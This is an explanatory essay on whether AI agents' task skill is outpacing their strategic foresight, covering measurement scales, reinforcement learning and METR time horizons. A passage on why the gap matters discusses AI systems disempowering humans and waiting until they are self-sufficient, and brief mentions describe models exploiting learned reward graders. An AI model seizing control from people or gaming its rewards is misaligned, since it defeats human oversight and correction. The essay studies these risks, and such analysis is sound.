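# Whether the gap between task skill and strategic foresight in AI is narrowing

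## What the gap is and what narrowing would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and then from further training on particular kinds of work. Since 2024, developers have also built them into agents, systems that take many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents now finish technical jobs that would take a skilled person many hours, but they have been worse at deciding what is worth doing and foreseeing where it will lead. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is narrowing, partly because of the words they use.

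Task skill is the ability to complete a defined piece of work whose success someone can judge soon after it ends. A cook who gets forty dinners out on a Friday night shows task skill, and everyone there knows by eleven o'clock how it went. Strategic foresight is the ability to choose aims, predict the long-term consequences of actions, including how other agents will respond, and plan accordingly. The restaurant's owner needs it when she considers opening a second branch. She will have to wait two or three years to find out whether she was right, and by then a competitor may have moved in next door because her branch showed that the street had customers.

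Foresight involves planning, prediction and judgement, and a system can be good at one without being good at the others. The owner plans by putting the steps in order, so that the licence arrives before she has to start paying for the lease. When a system compares several such sequences before taking the first step, researchers call it lookahead. The owner also predicts what will happen once she acts, such as how many diners will come and what the competitor will charge. A world model is whatever supplies these predictions, whether it is inside the system or outside it. She needs judgement to decide whether a second branch was the right aim, and whether to close it after a bad first winter, when no quick check will settle the matter. A chess program can plan many moves ahead because the rules fix exactly what each move does, but it has no model of what actions do outside the game. An election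 forecaster may predict well without planning anything. An AI system could likewise get better at planning while its judgement stayed the same, and a single figure for "foresight" would not show the difference.

A New York Times article of April 2026, reprinted in The Indian Express, describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. They failed to predict, just one step ahead, that he would arrive without the car. The article also makes the common claim that AI systems are "not good at planning ahead" because they reproduce patterns in their data. It offers no measurement to support this, and one trick question is not enough evidence for so broad a claim.

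### Where "jagged" comes from

Such unevenness is usually called "jagged", a term from management research. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting it. In one experiment, which had 18 tasks to do with developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. In the other, consultants used figures and interviews to solve a business problem, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between tasks GPT-4 could do and tasks it could not, and tasks that seem about equally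 hard to a person fell on opposite sides of it.

They had picked the business problem because it lay outside that frontier, so the 19 points show that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how common they were. Both experiments tested task skill in the sense above, since even the business problem had a correct answer. The gap between skill and foresight is one instance of jaggedness.

A year later, on 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted "jagged intelligence" as "the word I came up with" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but misjudge which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, pointed Karpathy to the 2023 paper within three minutes, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it.

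Karpathy contrasted AI with the human brain, in which, he wrote, many abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, writing that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI systems. An employer who promotes a good engineer to run projects relies on that correlation, perhaps too much, and there is even less reason to infer foresight from skill in an AI system.

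Jaggedness is unevenness measured against the usual human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) accept in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that a model with the same peaks and valleys as people therefore counts as smooth. Gregory Lewis (2026) questions the human baseline in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, remarking that a bat scientist would report that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". His point is fair, but the human pattern is a sensible comparison here because people built and run the power grids and supply chains on which AI systems depend.

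### Why the gap matters

An AI system might become able to take control away from people before it could survive without them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to define a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep its chips, power plants and robots running, and keep copying itself, if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point "would be taking themselves down with us", she wrote, and the research group AI Impacts also argues that such an act would probably doom the AI. A system with foresight would see this and could wait, but one with great skill and little foresight might disempower humans, ending their ability to direct their own future or correct AI systems, and then stop working when the electricity supply failed. This collapse isn't certain, because,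 as Cotra notes, AIs might keep control while humans continued to do the physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of fifty. It is also uncertain whether AI will develop foresight before it becomes able to disempower humans.

### Ratio, delay and threshold

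Someone who says that the gap is narrowing may mean that the ratio between the two abilities is getting smaller. They may instead mean that the time foresight will need to reach skill's current level is getting shorter, or that foresight is, or soon will be, good enough for some purpose, regardless of how skill has changed. The same figures can support one of these claims and refute another.

Suppose a laboratory could measure both abilities in hours, using something like METR's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In this invented example, skill starts at 16 hours and doubles every 4 months, while foresight starts at 1 hour and doubles every 8 months.

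| Months elapsed (invented figures) | Skill | Foresight | Skill divided by foresight | Months until foresight reaches the skill level of that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 1 hour | 16 (4 doublings) | 32 |
| 12 | 128 hours | about 2.8 hours | about 45 (5.5 doublings) | 44 |
| 32 | 4,096 hours | 16 hours | 256 (8 doublings) | 64 |

After a year, skill has doubled three times and foresight one and a half times. Foresight has nearly tripled, but the ratio of skill to foresight has grown from 4 doublings to 5.5. The delay before foresight reaches today's skill has also grown, from 32 months to 44, if "today's skill" means skill on the day the delay is measured. This moving target is more informative than the original 16 hours, because against a fixed target the delay falls to 20 months after a year, and any steady progress would count as narrowing.

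The gap can also widen by ratio while narrowing by delay. Suppose a new training method cuts foresight's doubling time from 8 months to 5 at month 12. Skill still doubles faster, so the ratio keeps growing. But the delay has shrunk, because foresight now needs 5.5 × 5 = 27.5 months to reach 128 hours, compared with the 32 months it needed at the outset to reach 16.

The threshold differs again because it does not depend on skill. If running a small shop took 2 hours of foresight on this imaginary scale, the system would pass that level in month 8, while the ratio was getting worse. In month 32, when the ratio is the largest in the table, foresight reaches 16 hours, which is where skill started.

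Morris and colleagues have proposed a formal measure similar to the ratio, which they call a "jaggedness index". They score a model on each task by how many human standard deviations its result is above or below the human average. They clip extreme scores at a limit, such as three, and the index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across tasks. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below the human average on every task. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, and the index falls to 0.91.

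The gap narrowed on this measure because the weaker ability caught up. The researchers offer this as an illustration of the method, and neither task has much to do with strategic foresight. The clipping also makes the index a problem to use here, because once both abilities passed three standard deviations, the index would be zero even if one were far ahead of the other.

### Lewis's objection about scales

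Lewis's main argument is that the scales do not measure distance, although everything in the previous paragraphs except the threshold assumes that they do. Saying how much better one system is than another requires an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. A ranking can be right even when the score is only loosely connected to the thing one cares about, but a claim about distance needs an almost law-like connection. Lewis holds that AI scores never have one, so they can rank systems but cannot measure how far apart they are.

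Time horizons look like a counterexample, since an hour is a real unit with a real zero. Lewis grants this but argues that treating capability as proportional to time leads to an absurd result. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability grew in proportion to the minutes, that single update was a greater advance than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. He admits that this comparison may be unfair, because the 80% horizon gives a less extreme result and the estimates are imprecise at the top of the range. But the same problem arises with any steady doubling, because the latest doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined. Lewis suspects that the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by ability, since the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty.

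The objection is a serious problem for the invented case, because the choice of scale determines whether the gap widens, stays constant or narrows. In hours, the gap widens. If foresight is reported as the square of its hours, every system keeps its place in the ranking, but foresight now rises from 1 to 8 over the year. That is three doublings, the same as skill, so the ratio stays constant. If the hours are cubed, the ranking is still the same, but foresight gains four and a half doublings and the gap shrinks from 4 doublings to 2.5. Squaring seems perverse here only because the example measured foresight in hours to begin with. Foresight has no agreed unit, so there is little reason to rule squaring out.

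Measuring in human standard deviations does not solve this problem. The size of a standard deviation depends on how much people vary at each task, so one standard deviation in mathematics may not represent the same amount of ability as one in visual reasoning.

Lewis accepts that people can put large gaps in rough order. In democracy, for example, the United States is further from North Korea than Iceland is from the United States. So a crude version of the ratio claim is still possible, since a model that programs like an expert but cannot run a kiosk is more lopsided than one that does both passably. But this rough ordering does not justify saying that the gap closed by a fifth last year.

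Delay is a slightly better measure of the gap, because months are a true unit. But measuring it requires matching a level of foresight with a level of skill, which again needs a common scale. One way around this is to define both levels by what people can do. For example, the delay could be the number of months between the date a model first matches a professional programmer at a day's work and the date one first matches a professional manager at planning a year's work. Until the later date arrives, though, predicting it means extending a trend, and whether that trend is a straight line depends on the scale used to plot it.

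The objection does not affect the threshold, because stretching the axis cannot move a system from below a mark to above it. In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier post that Lewis refers to, Lizka Vaintrob says that typical benchmark scores can help to rank models loosely and to track milestones ("can a model do X yet?"), but are very unreliable guides to the size of a jump. She makes an exception for measures with natural units, such as the number of steps ahead that an agent can reliably plan.

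A threshold is only as good as the test used to measure it, and Mitchell warns that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in real settings. Lewis recommends arguing about specific tasks instead of capability in general. Cotra, for instance, gave managing a profitable vending machine as something that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do in January 2026. At least two levels of foresight matter for the danger that she and AI Impacts describe. At the first, a system can recognise that power stations need their human staff and act accordingly. At the second, it can keep the power stations, the chip factories and the mines that supply them running for decades without human staff. The first level is presumably far lower than the second, and a test showing that a system had reached the first would not show whether it had reached the second.

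## What reinforcement learning trains and what it leaves untrained

Foresight could catch up with skill if the methods that improved skill also improved foresight. Since 2024 the most important of these methods has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, gets a score, and is then adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns depends on what the score measures and how soon it arrives, and skill and foresight differ in both respects.

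### How the training works

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about this kind of training, starts from the observation that it is often easier to check an answer than to show how to reach it. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run tests on code. A score from an automatic check like this, which requires no one's opinion, is called a verifiable reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training, which ran for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The training software used simple rules to score each attempt for a correct answer and the required format, then made the text of the better attempts more probable and that of the worse ones less probable.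 The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without having been shown how.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

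Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's mean reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. An older method trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. Using the group's mean instead saves a lot of computing. The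 full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

### Why long tasks give little signal

If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely to happen on the problems the model most needs to learn.

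If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups of 8 with both a success and a failure | Average number of attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 104 |
| 5% | 33.7% | about 24 |
| 10% | 57.0% | about 14 |
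| 50% | 99.2% | about 8 |

Long tasks tend to be near the top of this table because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from an error, finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 460-step task only 1% of the time. Real agents recover from some errors, so these figures overstate the problem.

With a different scoring rule, a model can learn from a group in which every attempt failed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give each failure a reward of −1 and include the whole group in training, which makes all the failed attempts less likely. But the model learns only what to avoid, and a long task has far more ways to fail than to succeed.

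Even a useful group of attempts gives little information about individual decisions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the algorithm gives every word fragment in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes a bad decision at step 40, spends 800 steps repairing the damage and then succeeds, the training reinforces the bad decision along with the repair. Working out which steps deserve the credit is called the credit-assignment problem. Averaging over many attempts helps, but a task with thousands of steps may require a great many attempts.

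Each attempt also takes time and money. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results took too long. That obstacle has since shrunk. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks, using 64 high-end graphics processors and nearly 14,000 attempts, each up to about 262,000 word fragments long. All three work for Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, so they have an interest in showing that training on such tasks works.

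More computing doesn't remove every obstacle, because the formula compares attempts that began from the same situation. Developers can reset a software project to its starting state as often as they like. But the restaurant owner from the previous section can't open her second branch eight times on the same street and wait three years for each result. Even if she could, later attempts would start from a different situation, because her competitor would remember the first.

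### Ways round the problem

The simplest remedy is to give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues rewarded an agent for the share of requested features that worked, so an attempt with 3 of 12 working scored 0.25. Better attempts therefore score higher than worse ones even if none is complete. They also set the reward to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before, since it might otherwise have learned to break old features to get new ones working.

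Intermediate rewards don't always help. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model trained with detailed rewards did about as well as one trained with a single reward at the end. A bigger problem for strategic work is that somebody has to know that an early step leads towards a good outcome before they can reward it. In a programming task, the list of features shows which steps do, but in a three-year business plan, knowing this requires the same forecast that the agent is supposed to learn to make.

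Developers can also start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves, which keeps its success rate near the middle of the range, where most groups are useful. Even so, the model may not get far beyond the task lengths it trained on. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that learned to navigate pictures of mazes up to five steps long. Before training, it almost always failed beyond two steps. Afterwards it could manage about six and had some success at seven, but its performance levelled off from eight steps onwards. A curriculum therefore has to keep supplying longer tasks, and these have to be longer versions of the same task. A week of running a restaurant isn't a short version of a three-year expansion, because a competitor has no time to respond within a week.

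Simulated workplaces make it possible to repeat the same situation. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automated way to build simulated tasks for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Each task has a fixed starting state, an example of a finished state, and a checking program that must return 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A checker can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong, for instance by accepting any file with the right name, so a second stage tries to break the checkers and repairs them.

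A simulation can run many times and faster than real life, but it contains only the consequences that its builders put in. If the simulated competitors never cut their prices, an agent will learn that it's safe to raise its own. (Developers have also begun to train agents to predict the outcomes of their actions.)

For work without a checkable answer, such as an essay or a research proposal, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model grade each attempt against it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on the "generation-verification gap", the idea that judging good work is easier than producing it. But Guo and colleagues found that models trained for a long time against such graders learned to exploit them. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, they therefore used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.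 *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that a learned reward is only as good as the people whose ratings it was trained on, and that a familiar result of optimizing too hard for one is longer answers that are no better.

I doubt that a good strategy is much easier to recognise than to produce (that is, that the generation-verification gap is large). Someone who can't make a good ten-year plan probably can't recognise one either, at least not when it is written. A rubric applied at that point rewards the plan for looking sensible.

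These methods also leave the choice of aims to people. In the coding tasks that Mehta and colleagues used, the instructions list what to build, which unusual cases to handle and what must stay the same, so the agent never has to assess whether the feature is worth building. The rule against breaking old features rewards a modest kind of foresight, since the agent has to work out what else its change will affect. In the cases they compared, the trained model tracked these effects better than the original. But the effects all appear within the same project, as soon as the tests run.

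### Whether progress has sped up

If reinforcement learning mainly improves checkable work, progress should have accelerated more there than elsewhere. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests for acceleration in four measures. It fits eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and tests how well each curve predicts later results from earlier ones, mainly over the following six months.

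In data since 2023, Epoch AI found faster-than-linear progress on three measures: its own index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Across the three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

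The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five chances to submit working code without outside tools, and developers may not have trained them for such restricted conditions. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning as the cause, but developers also began letting models use much more computing while answering over the same few months, so the timing can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that other work may not have sped up as much. None of the four measures tests strategic foresight. If foresight has stayed on its old trend, the gap, measured as a ratio, has been widening since 2024. Lewis's objection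 about scales also applies, because "two to three times as fast" is a claim about distances on a scale.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%, the model may have learned something new or become more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so a large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

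Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

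Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one answer. They also found that the base models could already have written the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training mainly brings out existing abilities, whereas distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, can add new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, without outside help, ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains.

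One reply is that the training stopped too early. According to Yao and colleagues, training first raises the probability of good solutions that the model already finds often, which lowers the probability of the others. Once the common solutions can hardly become more likely, a rare but better one may start to. They cite prolonged-training experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which models produced kinds of solution they had not produced before.

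Longer training alone is not enough, though. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

They attribute this to training mostly on problems that the model could already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't add to the set of problems it can solve and may narrow its range of solutions. After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score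 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that a falling total can hide real gains, although it comes from one small model and one training set.

The maze experiment is a clearer case of a new ability. The base model never solved a maze of five or more steps with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts, but *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* reports that the trained model solved some.

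Cai and colleagues got a larger and more general effect by adding worked solutions to the training. Across five small models, standard training lowered the 256-attempt score by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which the models studied worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond their limit before practising by reinforcement learning. The score rose 9.8 points above that of the base models. This supports their method, but it also fits Yue and colleagues' point about distillation, because the worked solutions came from outside the models.

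Ordinary reinforcement learning runs on small models seem mostly to bring out abilities the models already have, and new abilities appear when training concentrates on problems they fail to solve. Nearly all of this evidence concerns short problems with one right answer, and the largest developers train much bigger models for much longer.

The dispute matters less for foresight than it first appears to, because making a model reliable on its first try would be a real gain in foresight even if it had the ability all along. A success among 256 attempts is useful only if somebody can identify it, and a strategic decision usually allows one attempt and no quick check. A model that has read a great deal of history and business writing may well have some foresight to bring out, but there is no reward yet that would do it.

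### Transfer to other kinds of work

That reward may be unnecessary if training on checkable work also improves performance on work that can't be checked. Evidence from transfer between checkable subjects is mixed. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains in nine of twelve cases where a model was trained on one subject and tested on another. Training on mathematics improved performance in every other subject, while training on database queries made performance in mathematics worse.

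Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that gains from reinforcement learning could vanish in subjects that call for a different kind of reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests one reason. When trained on other subjects, models improved most in mathematics, programming and science. They improved little in logic, simulation and work with tables, which are rarer in the text that models first learn from. We would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly brings out what models have already learned.

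Results on longer tasks are somewhat encouraging. After Mehta and colleagues trained it, the coding model completed 5 of 20 very large software projects, up from 1, although its training had included nothing on that scale. Experts estimated that some of these projects would take a person up to 400 hours. The size of the gain is uncertain because it comes from one run on 20 tasks. On another benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. This fits the three researchers' view that the model learned "a way of finishing work", which is valuable but still task skill. They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on long office tasks, with no programming, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

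Results are less encouraging for games that unfold over many turns, which are closer to strategy. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that skill in one such game seldom carried over to another. Training on FrozenLake, where a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. Training can teach a default strategy that suits one game but not the next. Someone relying on such an agent in an unfamiliar situation might have only its past success to judge it by.

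*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training transfers to work that can't be checked automatically. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. Another model then compared the copies' answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. On one test, the untrained model won 26.5% of these comparisons. After training on mathematics with an automatic check, it won 64.2%, so a good deal carried over. Training on conversation, with a reward model that had learned human preferences, raised the win rate to 79.4%. It also improved mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training had.

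More checkable data didn't close the gap. A model that others had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, won 65.0%. Judges often favour long or heavily formatted answers, but correcting for this didn't remove the gap. Open-ended quality therefore seems to need its own reward. Developers have one for conversation, because people can say which of two replies they prefer as soon as they have read them, but such quick preferences can't show which of two long-term plans would have worked.

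## Task length as a measure of planning ability

The best-known evidence that AI agents are getting better at long tasks is METR's time horizon, which has grown from seconds to about a working week. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and an AI system may be able to finish a long task without looking far ahead. Its growth therefore may not mean that AI systems can plan further ahead, though people often interpret it that way because a person usually has to plan a week-long project.

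### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

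To find out how long the tasks take, METR had skilled professionals attempt most of them and timed those who succeeded. It used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results.

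For each model, the researchers fit a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

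An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches at a task length of h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a little over a third of two-hour tasks and about 14% of eight-hour tasks.

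Kwa and colleagues use the time a task takes people as a stand-in for its difficulty. They adapted the idea from educational testing, where statisticians instead infer how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. The model's own working time does not enter the formula. A 16-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks as hard as those that take people 16 hours, not that it can foresee what will happen 16 hours from now.

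### From seconds to a working week

The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and reached 40 minutes in December 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-5 at three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 131 days since 2023.

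By then METR was running out of long tasks. Even the enlarged suite had only 31 that took people eight hours or more, and it is hard to set an upper limit on a model's ability when it solves some of the hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so it would have to build longer ones. By May it was warning on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

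METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports new evaluations of public models. The new task suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

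Both figures are second-hand, and "about a working week" is very approximate, given how wide the interval was for Opus 4.6. The lengths of the added tasks are also estimates, which are less reliable than measured times, though paying several people to spend weeks on the same task would be expensive.

If the doubling continued at this rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month in a little over seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their slower trend and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031.

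### What a constant failure rate would predict

Suppose that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task and can't recover. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of task length:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Success falls to 80% when t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

An agent without foresight should do worse on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. Its early mistakes would cause trouble later, so its risk of failure would rise as the work went on. Its success rate would stay high on short tasks and then drop sharply, so its 80% horizon would be more than 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

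The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is much smaller than predicted. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the measured figure as 27 minutes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a predicted 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 50% horizons were five times as long as their 80% horizons, a ratio of 0.2, so the mismatch isn't limited to one model.

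The table compares the constant failure rate with a logistic curve drawn through the two horizons METR measured for Opus 4.5. The other figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
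| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

On the logistic curve, Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant failure rate per minute predicts. Some of this difference could be noise, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the lower end a constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of only 35 minutes. The choice of curve matters less, because even if the constant-rate model were true, a logistic curve matched to it around the midpoint would give an 80% horizon of about 106 minutes, about four times the measured one.

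A more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the agent. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. If tasks of every length are split evenly between the two kinds, its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. This agent never recovers from an error. The ratio is low because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the kind it is good at.

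So the mismatch is evidence against the single error rate assumed in the earlier calculation about 100-step tasks, but it doesn't show whether the agent plans. The ratio would be low if the agent got better at recovering from errors as a task went on. It would also be low if the agent faced a mixture of tasks, which could hide a weakness in planning.

A better test would divide one long task into parts and compare an agent's success on the parts with its success on the whole. If an agent completed each of eight parts 90% of the time when given them separately, it would be expected to complete the whole task 43% of the time, assuming independent errors. A much lower rate would suggest that the agent had trouble planning, because whoever divided the task had already done some of the planning when the agent received the parts separately. A time horizon doesn't allow this comparison because it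 pools different tasks.

### Long tasks made of short steps

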